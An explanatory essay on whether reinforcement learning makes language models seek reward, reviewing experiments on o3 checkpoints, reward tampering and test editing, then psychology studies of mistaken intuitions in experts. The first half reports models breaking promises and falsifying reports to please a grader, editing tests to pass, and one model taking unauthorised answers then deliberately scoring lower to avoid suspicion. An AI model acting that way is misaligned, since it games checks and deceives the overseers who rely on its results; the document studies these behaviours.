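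Training probably won't reach the highest possible score. Current models often finish training without having tried some of the reward hacks that would have earned them more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. Developers also select among models themselves. For example, they can run an "honest test", which credibly offers a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, whereas a model that wanted to be deployed would decline. For these reasons, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone leaves out other motivations that are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

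A researcher who uses this kind of argument is making a forecast, because the argument can fail at several points but doesn't assume that reward defines the goal.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Kludges become harder to assemble as the number of different tasks grows, because a new task may need a new habit, whereas every task has a grader. *Physics of RL* models this with a system of equations. In the equations, each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or doesn't, and the model has a separate skill for each approach. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it.

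In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can win by starting with a higher score and keeping its lead because the direct approach learns slowly, or by starting level and learning much faster. If the direct approach catches up early, training no longer favours reasoning about the grader. With many environments, what the model learns in one also helps in others, so varied training can favour such reasoning. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations in which the environments differed from one another gave the same overall result.

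In the equations, getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the attempts that reason about the grader, which is unlikely for something like programming. The equations also leave out how hard each skill is to learn. A commenter observed that including this could change the result in either direction. If one skill at pleasing graders could replace hundreds of separate skills, there would be much less to learn. But if pleasing the grader still required the separate skill in each environment, it would be one more thing to learn, with little benefit.

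Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, shows how to replace such assumptions with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models. Variety probably isn't the only thing that matters. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that start strong tend to get stronger, so two models could learn the same rewarded behaviour for different reasons.

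### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers trained each model a little further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, that treated the belief as fact. Stating the belief in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on the belief, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

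A single belief would have left the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, might start writing them because it infers that users like them too. So the documents gave the grader one preference and a rival authority the opposite one. The rival was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. A second copy of the model got documents with the two preferences swapped. For a feature f, such as using list comprehensions, the measure is

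grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival prefers the opposite − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite and the rival prefers f

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted both rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models to cover every pair of authorities, three features of coding style and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little in pairings of other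 authorities, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing a task. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its assignment without the tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completion and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the early checkpoint. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rates were 9% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one. A second evaluation,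 where success required falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents also pushed the models towards honesty just by bringing the subject up. That would explain why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set, but not why the two sets had different effects.

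To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. For list comprehensions on the short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gaps were 2 and 15.

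The selection argument would lead us to expect the growing gap in o3, so the gap makes the forecast more credible. It does not justify inferring a model's goal from its reward. Redwood rewarded both of its models for passing tests, but the gap rose by 53 points in one and 13 in the other. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken in the training more deeply. The reward alone gave no grounds to predict a difference.

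It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond o3, since the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warned that a null result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up.

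The late o3 checkpoint's ultimate goal is also unclear. The measure counts a model as reward-seeking whether the grader's approval is its final goal or a means of protecting another goal. When colleagues described the checkpoint as "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", and so less worrying, a researcher who had studied its reasoning replied in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that "we can't tell what it is".

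### What Turner conceded and what he predicted

Turner's 2022 forecast depended partly on timing. He argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started pursuing it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. He withdrew this argument in December 2025. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. In the selection formula above, Turner had assumed p was zero during the period that mattered, and he now accepted that it need not be.

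Turner gave two other reasons for considering reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and may act it out. Developers could also probably get a language model to prioritise reward just by telling it to. Turner changed his forecast because he had learned something about language models, without needing to change his view of what reward does.

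Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study of reward tampering. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. The researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously broken.

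The result counts against the idea that a model will seize control of its reward whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, because a model might want a high reward and still leave the reward function alone, either because it expected to be caught or because tampering never occurred to it. Turner himself noted that no experiments had tested reward optimisation without tampering. He argued that a model's written reasoning could not replace such experiments, since "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be loose wording, imitation of how AIs talk in stories, or a step towards another goal. Seven months later, the o3 experiments provided some of the missing evidence by measuring what models did when their beliefs about the grader changed.

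Turner also made two predictions with explicit criteria. He would lose the first if someone published a credible demonstration of a system that met all of these conditions:

- When it has to choose, it takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. It does this more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
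- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task does not count.

To give up the second prediction, he would also need evidence that the behaviour did not come from stereotypes about AI. Any one of these would be enough: a replication in a model that had never read about AI, a demonstration that the behaviour persisted after those stereotypes were removed, or a credible analysis that traced it to reinforcement learning alone.

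The o3 results come close to meeting the condition about standard training, because the tendency grew during an ordinary capability run. They only partly test the choice between reward and task. In the 87% result, the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the model did not have to choose. The reverse case is a better test, since the late checkpoint gave up the task 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But a model could also keep its promise out of honesty, and two evaluations are not a diverse set. The choice is clearer in a transcript where a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. However, the researchers picked that example by hand, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

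None of these cases involves an attempt to influence the reward signal. The closest episode Højmark and colleagues mention comes from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was an attempt to deceive an evaluator, but a single episode cannot establish a reliable preference. As of December 2026, these results refute neither of Turner's predictions, though they make reward-seeking in a broader sense harder to dismiss.

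The table sorts the main inferences by what it would take to defend them.

| Inference | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained the model on a reward, so it wants the reward. | Invalid | Policies with different goals can earn the same reward. |
| Reward is not the target by definition, so models will not seek it. | Invalid | Reward-seeking could arise for other reasons. |
| The model hard-coded the test answers, so it is reward-seeking. | Invalid | A narrow habit can produce the same behaviour. |
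| The program picks whichever action has the highest predicted reward, so it pursues predicted reward. | Valid | The conclusion follows from how the program chooses. |
| Thinking about the grader sometimes occurs and raises reward, so a simple policy-gradient update strengthens it on average. | Valid | The conclusion follows from the update rule, if both premises hold. |
| More varied training will make reward-seeking more common. | Empirical | It depends on how well each skill transfers and what it costs to learn. |
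| Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, so it will grow in other models. | Empirical | The trend comes from one run, and an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3 failed. |
| Standard reinforcement learning will not produce models that tamper with their reward. | Empirical | Tampering was rare in one experiment, and later models may differ. |

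## Do mistaken intuitions survive in people who know better, including scientists?

People who learn the principle about reward may still have the intuition that reward is the goal. Psychologists call this coexistence, meaning that an earlier intuition remains active alongside the correct idea and competes with it. The older view of conceptual change is that a correct theory replaces the mistaken one. The two views predict different behaviour from people who know the science, and psychologists have tested these predictions in students and working scientists.

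### Is air made of matter?

In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published the test that many later studies have adapted. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements came in matched sets, such as "rocks are composed of matter" and the same sentence about numbers, air and fire. The sentence is true of rocks and false of numbers, both scientifically and intuitively. It is true of air but feels false, because air seems like empty space, and it is false of fire but feels true. Since only the subject changes, grammar cannot explain why people find air and fire harder than rocks and numbers.

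If science lessons had replaced the childish idea that matter is whatever one can see or touch, students would recognise air as matter as easily as they do rocks. If the idea survives, both the intuitive and the scientific answer come to mind, and students need time to choose between them and sometimes choose wrongly. The students in the study took almost half a second longer over statements that conflicted with intuition, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) summarises the study and notes that the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

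Some of these errors are weak evidence about people who know better. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) describes an earlier round with 65 students, who got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right and 50% of those about mechanics. They would have done as well by guessing, so many of them had probably never learned the science. The results for physiology and fractions are better evidence. Students got 71% of the conflicting statements about physiology right, such as "coral is alive", and 74% of those about fractions, but took more than half a second longer over them than over the matched statements. The delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

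Students might also answer slowly because they learned the counterintuitive facts less well, not because an old idea competes with them. Against this, Scientific American pointed out that the most accurate students in the 2012 study were especially slow on conflicting statements, whereas better learning should have made them faster. But careful people tend to be both slower and more accurate, whatever they have learned. By contrast, Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, found that among 134 students, those who had taken more science and mathematics courses tended to judge counterintuitive statements slightly faster, with correlations of about 0.2. Comparing stronger and weaker students therefore doesn't settle whether competition from old ideas causes the delay.

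Familiar word pairs could also explain the delay, since "tiger" goes with "alive" more readily than "mushroom" does. Shtulman and Legare measured how often the subject and predicate of each statement appeared together in a database of millions of documents. They also asked students to rate each item for features that people intuitively associate with life or matter, such as moving on its own or being visible. Both measures predicted speed and accuracy, but the ratings explained three to five times as much of the variation. So intuitive expectations account for more of the difficulty than word pairs do, whether or not those expectations amount to a theory.

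### Biologists, physicists and other professors

Students may have had too little practice for the new idea to displace the old one, so Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill tested biology professors as well as undergraduates in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009). They showed people the names of plants, animals and non-living things one at a time and asked whether each was alive. Young children often say that plants are not alive and that moving things such as rivers are. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals, and had trouble with non-living things that move or occur in nature.

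The professors worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught biology for an average of 25 years, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. The difference between plants and animals was smaller for them than for the students, but it remained. They showed no apparent advantage over the students on non-living things. The professors surely knew that an orchid is alive, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their difficulty with plants.

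In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested for a different childhood intuition. A teleological explanation accounts for something by its purpose, as in "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion". Physical scientists reject such explanations of nature. Yet physical scientists from leading American universities accepted more of the unwarranted explanations when they had to answer quickly than when they could take as long as they wanted. The hurried scientists were still highly accurate on control items. If time pressure had merely made them careless, they should have done worse on those too.

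The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted explanations overall than undergraduates or other adults their age. In a second study, however, the scientists and humanities scholars did not differ in their tendency to accept such explanations. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston concluded that long education reduces the error, but specialising in science does not reduce it further.

Shtulman and Harrington gave the 200 statements from the 2012 study to 104 students and 48 older adults, including 11 humanities professors and 10 science professors. The table shows how the older groups performed on counterintuitive statements compared with intuitive ones.

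| Group | Loss of accuracy | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 9 percentage points | 0.46 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 percentage points | 0.82 seconds |
| Older adults who were not professors | 20 percentage points | 0.72 seconds |

The differences in extra time were not statistically significant, and Shtulman and Harrington concluded that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people. Ten scientists are too few to support that conclusion. Their delay was a little over half that of the humanities professors, and a study this small could easily miss a real benefit of expertise. The study does show that the science professors, as a group, still had a delay.

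Many of these scientists were also answering questions outside their specialties. The science professors came from six departments, including psychology and geology, and the questions covered topics from fractions to germs. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, observe that even a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may consider whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else. Alignment researchers think about reward far more often than most biologists think about that question, so these studies may overstate how much the reward-as-goal intuition interferes with alignment researchers' judgments. The studies may also understate it, because the fact that plants are alive is simpler than the principle about reward, and the biologists had known it for much longer than alignment researchers have known the principle.

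### Evidence for inhibition

If the old idea survives, people who give the correct answer may have to suppress it. Shtulman and Harrington describe a 2007 experiment in which Kevin Dunbar and colleagues scanned the brains of adults watching pairs of balls fall. In some displays, a large and a small ball fell at the same rate, as physics predicts, and in others the larger one fell faster. Some participants correctly judged the equal fall natural and the unequal fall unnatural. While watching the equal fall, these people showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area associated with detecting errors and conflict.

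Later researchers scanned the brains of experts and novices as they judged electric circuits. Shtulman and Legare report that physics experts showed more activity than novices in areas associated with monitoring errors and inhibiting responses. This fits coexistence, because experts who still had the mistaken intuition would need to suppress it, while novices who believed it and experts who had lost it completely would have nothing to suppress. But those areas are active in many kinds of difficult judgment. The experts seem to have been resolving a conflict, but the scans don't show which idea they suppressed.

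People with Alzheimer's disease provide related evidence, because the disease can weaken inhibition. In research that Shtulman and Harrington review, patients asked what it means to be alive were more likely to mention movement than eating, breathing or growing. They tended to judge the sun alive and flowers not alive, even without time pressure, while healthy people of the same age did not. The patients showed no impairment on tests of physical reasoning with the same processing demands. These particular errors would be hard to explain if the childhood idea had been erased. But this evidence concerns ideas formed in early childhood, and the disease affects more than inhibition, so it is weak evidence about healthy adults who acquired a mistaken idea at work.

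### What priming and teaching change

A reminder or a lesson might keep the old intuition from coming to mind, or it might only help people overrule it. Shtulman and Young reasoned that accuracy and speed could distinguish these possibilities. If the intuition no longer came to mind, people would have nothing to suppress, so they would answer counterintuitive statements both more accurately and faster. If they only became better at overruling it, their accuracy would rise but the delay could remain.

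Their first experiment tested priming, the use of a cue to bring an idea to mind. One hundred undergraduates each judged 480 statements about life and matter. For two seconds between statements, 34 students saw scientific images, 32 saw everyday images and 34 saw only a cross. For statements of the form "x has weight", the scientific images were diagrams showing weight as a downward force, and the everyday images showed things like barbells and scales. The diagrams suggest the sense of weight that applies to clouds as well as bricks, whereas a barbell suggests how heavy something feels in the hand.

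Students who saw the scientific images were more accurate but no faster. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.57 times those of students who saw the cross and 1.49 times those of students who saw everyday images. Across all three groups, correct answers took an average of 124 milliseconds longer for counterintuitive statements than for intuitive ones (1,064 versus 940 milliseconds).

The result is weaker evidence about conflict than it first appears. Scientific images did not reliably help more with counterintuitive statements than with intuitive ones, so they may simply have made students more careful. Shtulman and Young thought this unlikely, partly because students were no less accurate with everyday images than with the cross. But scientific images could make students more careful without everyday images, such as barbells, making them careless, so this argument does not rule the explanation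 out. The delay was also unexpectedly shorter with everyday images (103 milliseconds) than with the cross (140 milliseconds), perhaps because having any image to guide them saved students some deliberation.

The second experiment is more informative because it had a built-in control. Another 138 undergraduates judged 240 statements about life and matter, completed a seven-minute tutorial on one subject, and then judged 240 new statements about both. The tutorial on life explained that living things need energy, grow, respond to their surroundings and reproduce. It also addressed the mistaken idea that being alive means moving by oneself, giving the examples of algae, which are alive but do not seem to move, and comets, which move but are not alive. The tutorial on matter did the same for the idea that matter must be visible or touchable.

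Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92% in the subject their tutorial covered. The accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from ten percentage points to four in that subject but did not shrink in the other. More practice or greater attention would have helped with both subjects, so the tutorial must have caused the improvement.

The tutorial made students more accurate, but their gains in speed came from practice with the task. Students responded faster after the tutorial, and the average delay for counterintuitive statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds. But the delay shrank by about the same amount for both subjects, including the one they had not studied, and it had already begun to shrink during the first 240 statements, before any teaching.

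The results suggest that seven minutes of teaching changed students' answers without removing the old idea. The initial accuracy gap indicates that the old idea was still present when the experiment began. If the tutorial had then removed it, the delay should have shrunk more for the subject students had studied, but it didn't. The results don't rule out a larger effect from years of use. Professional scientists judge counterintuitive ideas faster than other people do, and Shtulman and Young infer that expertise can reduce the conflict.

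By analogy, an alignment researcher who has just read an explanation of reward might answer questions about it correctly while the thought "trained on it, so wants it" still comes to mind. That is an inference from undergraduates judging short sentences. A delay of a tenth of a second would not matter to someone spending a week on an essay. For the coexistence of the intuition and the correct principle to explain mistakes in the essay, the writer would also have to follow the intuition sometimes, even with plenty of time to think.

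### Researchers' errors in their own work

Researchers also make mistakes about statistics they use professionally, and the best-known studies of these mistakes used questionnaires rather than rapid judgments. In the 1971 paper *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at meetings of the American Psychological Association and a group of mathematical psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, with z = 2.23. The z-score measures the size of an effect relative to the random variation expected in a sample. Respondents then estimated the chance that a further 10 people, analyzed as a separate group, would produce a significant result in the same direction.

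The median answer was 85%. If the first experiment measured the true effect exactly, the second would reach significance only about 47% of the time. Halving the sample reduces the expected z-score to 2.23/√2 ≈ 1.58, slightly below the 1.645 required in a one-tailed test. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

Many of these people could presumably have done the calculation, since their work included deciding how many subjects to test. The exact answer depends on what one believed before the first experiment, but a sceptical starting point would usually lower it, so this does not justify the 85% estimate. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people intuitively expect a small sample to resemble its population more closely than chance allows. The study is close to the alignment case because the respondents faced a professional problem and their intuitive answer conflicted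 with available theory. But they were giving estimates, and the study does not establish that they would have relied on them after working through the problem.

A 2002 study by Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss tested knowledge of p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, not the probability that there is no real effect. For example, researchers might test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. If their experiments detect half of the real effects and give a false alarm for 5% of the wrong ideas, they will get 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. About 47% of their significant results will be false, even though each had a p-value below 0.05.

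Haller and Krauss gave people at six German universities six statements about an experiment with a p-value of 0.01. One was that the result gave the probability that there was no effect. All six were false, and the instructions warned that none of them might be correct. All 44 psychology students still accepted at least one statement as true, as did about 90% of 39 research psychologists and 80% of 30 people who taught statistics or research methods.

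The format leaves some room for misreading, however. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues later used similar lists of false statements to test how researchers interpret confidence intervals, and concluded that the researchers tested had no reliable knowledge of the correct interpretation. Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich replied that the data did not support this conclusion and that the study's account of the correct interpretation was misleading. The disagreement over whether reward is an "objective" is similar, because in both cases a person may agree with a sentence in a sense its author did not intend.

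Blakeley McShane and David Gal found a more elementary error in 2016. They described a study to researchers in which one group of cancer patients lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and another lived 7.5 months, then asked which group had lived longer on average, considering only the patients in the study. The answer is the first group, whatever the p-value. Most researchers answered correctly when the description gave a p-value of 0.01, but when it gave 0.27, many said that there was no difference or that they could not tell.

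McShane and Gal reported a similar pattern among statisticians in 2017. Their question was explicitly limited to people in the study, which makes it less likely that readers used to drawing conclusions about populations answered about future patients by mistake. They also asked researchers which of two drugs would be more likely to help a new patient, and which they would choose. The p-value distorted choices less than judgments of likelihood, particularly when the choice had personal consequences. In one of several comments published with the article, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin argued that replacing p-values with another summary would not solve the problem, because researchers also need to accept more uncertainty.

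In the 2016 research, the p-value had much less effect on people without statistical training. An untrained reader compares 8.2 with 7.5, but a trained one has learned to treat results above 0.05 as showing no difference. The mistaken rule therefore came from professional education, and it overrode a comparison that almost anyone can make.

### An intuition acquired in adulthood

The researchers who made errors about p-values are a better comparison for alignment researchers than the biologists are. Those researchers learned about p-values as adults and were answering questions about their own work without time pressure. Alignment researchers also usually learn about reward functions as adults, although they may already have an idea from much earlier in life that people work for rewards because they want them.

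Whether it matters that an intuition began in childhood depends on why intuitions persist. Shtulman and Harrington consider that intuitive theories may be like visual illusions, which remain even when we know they are false. If that persistence depends on how young children's minds develop, it gives no reason to expect an idea picked up in graduate school to persist in the same way. They also suggest that everyday speech and experience keep an intuition useful. People still see the sun move across the sky and talk about sunsets after they learn that the earth turns. That explanation could apply to an adult who constantly hears that an agent "maximises reward".

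Shtulman and Valcarcel expected people to experience more conflict from ideas they gave up later in life. Their 2011 paper reports an average delay of 507 milliseconds in subject areas where students usually change their ideas after age ten, compared with 375 in areas where they change them earlier. But the paper's figures for individual areas reverse the order, averaging about 300 milliseconds for the later group and 376 for the earlier one. The study therefore gives no firm basis for predicting how strongly an idea given up in adulthood would persist.

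The research on p-values shows that professionals can hold mistaken ideas they acquired as adults, but not that those ideas coexist with correct ones. Haller and Krauss did not check whether each respondent could define a p-value, so some of the teachers may never have understood it. Shtulman and his colleagues have better evidence that correct and mistaken ideas compete, but their tasks involved quick judgments and mostly childhood intuitions. An alignment researcher could therefore plausibly accept the principle about reward and still be drawn to the mistaken intuition. Neither group of studies measured how often this would affect a considered argument.

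## Is the mistaken intuition one theory or many pieces?

An intuition that survives alongside the correct idea might be a theory, with a few assumptions that lead to the same error on every problem. Or it might be a loose collection of hunches, each of which comes to mind only in some situations. Researchers who study conceptual change have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly over children's and students' ideas about physics. The answer affects how to correct the error, because a good counterexample can discredit a theory but may discredit only one hunch out of many.

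### Conditions for giving up an idea

In 1982, Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, modelled learning on the way scientists change theories. Students can often handle something new with the concepts they already have, which Posner and colleagues called assimilation. When those concepts fail, students have to replace or reorganise them, which is accommodation. Accommodation usually requires four conditions:

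- The person is dissatisfied with the old conception, having met puzzles that it seems unable to solve.
- The new conception is intelligible, so the person can work out what the world would be like if it were true.
- It is plausible, meaning that it seems able to solve those puzzles and fits what else the person knows. Physicists once resisted geologists' estimates of the Earth's age because they knew of no energy source that could have kept the sun burning for so long.
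- It is fruitful, opening up new questions to investigate.

Understanding an idea takes more than learning its vocabulary. Posner and colleagues interviewed physics students and instructors about special relativity and asked them to read and repeat an explanation of why two clocks disagree. One student repeated it fluently but never compared it with the solution she had just attempted. An instructor who had never taught relativity said he did not remember the explanation because he had been using it to sort out his own ideas. Posner and colleagues also noted that people can apply the formulas of relativity without revising how they think about space and time.

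An alignment researcher could similarly define a mesa-objective without revising how they think about reward. If so, the missing condition may be dissatisfaction, because assuming that a model wants its reward usually predicts its behaviour well as long as it stays in situations like those in its training. The assumption would work for the coin policy until someone moved the coin. Shah's team, by contrast, had reason to find the principle fruitful because they needed it to design examples of goal misgeneralization.

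The four conditions assume that people have a central conception to give up. Strike and Posner later questioned this themselves, writing in 1992 that misconceptions very likely don't always exist in a developed form during teaching. A student might instead put one together on the spot to answer a question.

### A theory, many pieces or the wrong category

Theory-theory is the view that people's untrained ideas about a subject form a coherent theory, which can explain and predict, and which they must eventually replace or restructure. The psychologist Susan Carey is one of its best-known advocates. In *Cognitive science and science education* (1986), she observed that school science texts often introduce more new words per page than foreign-language texts do. Unlike language students, science students don't already have the concepts that the new words name. If they have their own theory of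 the subject, they can learn the new words and keep thinking with their old concepts.

The usual example of such a theory is impetus. Many students believe that throwing a ball puts a force into it, and that the ball slows down as this force runs out. With these two assumptions they can answer questions about any moving object, though often wrongly. A physicist would say that the only forces on the ball after it leaves the hand are gravity and air resistance.

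In Stella Vosniadou's version, a framework theory constrains children's specific explanations. *The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes the framework as a set of assumptions that children do not know they are making, such as that unsupported objects fall down, that motion needs explaining but rest does not, and that force and heat are properties of objects. Vosniadou and William Brewer had earlier used this idea to explain children's models of the Earth. A child who learns that the Earth is round, but still assumes that unsupported objects fall down, may picture it as a pancake with people living on top. Vosniadou calls such compromises synthetic models. She expects conceptual change to be slow because the framework is harder for children to change than a specific explanation.

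Andrea diSessa argues that people start with hundreds or thousands of small intuitions from everyday experience, not a theory of motion. He calls this account knowledge in pieces, and the intuitions phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One example is "more effort begets more result" (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004, *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*). If a cart speeds up for no apparent reason, people are puzzled until they find someone pushing harder, and then they need no further explanation. Which p-prim comes to mind depends on the situation. diSessa treats impetus as about half a dozen p-prims that happen to work together for thrown objects but often don't in other situations.

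diSessa and colleagues cite an experiment by Ranney that shows how much the situation can matter. Ranney asked people to predict the path of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and of a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20% predicted the same path for both. Even when people said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, their drawings matched only 31% of the time.

Michelene Chi attributes some misconceptions to putting a concept in the wrong basic category. For example, students treat heat, which is a process, as a substance that flows into objects and stays trapped there. New facts about heat don't correct this, because students interpret them as facts about a substance. In later work, Chi contrasted processes that have a controlling agent with emergent ones such as diffusion, in which many small events produce an overall pattern without being directed toward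 it. Ioannides and Vosniadou agreed that children put force in the wrong category. But they took Chi to expect a fairly sudden change once a learner finds the right category, whereas they expected many smaller changes first.

### Is there a force on the stone?

Ioannides and Vosniadou tested whether children's ideas about force were coherent. They interviewed 105 children, from kindergarten to ninth grade, at a school in Thessaloniki, Greece. The children saw drawings of stones and balloons standing on the ground, perched on a hill, falling, or being pushed or thrown. The interviewers asked 27 questions, either about whether there was a force on an object and why, or about how two situations compared.

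Children who meant different things by "force" could give opposite answers. One question compared a stone that a man had thrown with a stone at rest. Katerina said that only the stone at rest had a force, because the man could not throw it. For her, force was something like the strength to resist being moved. Anna said that the thrown stone had more force, because it "leaves with great force".

The researchers first divided the questions into sets, such as those about falling objects, and assigned each child's answers and reasons in each set to a category. They then compared the child's categories across all the sets with the pattern expected from a child who used one meaning of force throughout. They began with four meanings: a force inside heavy objects, a force that objects acquire by moving, a push or pull, and gravity. Almost no children fitted the patterns for a push or pull alone or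 gravity alone, so the researchers added combinations. With seven meanings, they could classify 93 of the 105 children (88.6%) as consistent.

diSessa and colleagues repeated much of the study in English with 30 American children and teenagers. They used ten sets of questions, each with two situations and a comparison, and worked out which answers each of the seven meanings allowed. They coded whether a person saw a force, where it came from and which force was greater, but they left out the person's reasons, which they found diverse and often vague. One disallowed answer counted as a miss for the whole set.

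Only 5 of the 30 participants fully matched any meaning. The researchers then allowed two misses out of ten and excluded the preschoolers, some of whom seemed to be playing a game. Even so, only 10 of the remaining 21 matched a meaning, and nine of those were in a broad category for people who mentioned gravity along with other forces.

The exact proportions are uncertain with so few people, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. diSessa and colleagues sometimes asked about a "push or pull" instead of a force, but the wording changed few people's answers. Dropping the comparisons that the Greek study did not include also made no real difference. The researchers then checked whether the Americans shared some other set of meanings. They found only 11 pairs of people with similar answers, far fewer than seven shared meanings would produce, although random answers would have produced almost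 none.

diSessa and colleagues said they did not understand the discrepancy, but they suggested several possible causes. They may have given people more time to reconsider. The Greek researchers may have seen more consistency than there was, because they scored answers in groups. Greek schools teach mechanics earlier. And the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength and power, which could have led Greek children towards the idea of a force inside heavy objects. Ioannides and Vosniadou had raised this last possibility themselves.

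How the Greek team built its categories may also have mattered. The team added the combined meanings after seeing the children's answers, so the 88.6% partly measures how well the categories fit the data that suggested them. Such categories tend to fit new people less well, even when the language and school system are the same.

### What counts as coherent?

The two teams also disagreed about what counts as a theory. In the Greek study, 24 children said that stationary objects have a force because of their weight and that moving objects acquire an extra one. Ioannides and Vosniadou counted these children as consistent because they applied each idea in the situations it covered. But someone with two separate intuitions, one for heavy things and one for moving things, would give the same answers.

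diSessa and colleagues therefore asked about situations that the seven meanings did not cover, choosing most of them because earlier work on p-prims suggested that people would treat them differently. One question compared a ball whirling on a string with a ball rolling around inside a circular tube. To a physicist the two are equivalent, but 12 of the 18 people who answered said that the forces were different. In another, a large block leaned on a small one, and then a small one leaned on a large one. Of the eight people in the gravity category who answered, seven changed their answer depending on which block was leaning. So people whom the Greek scheme would have grouped together did not reason alike.

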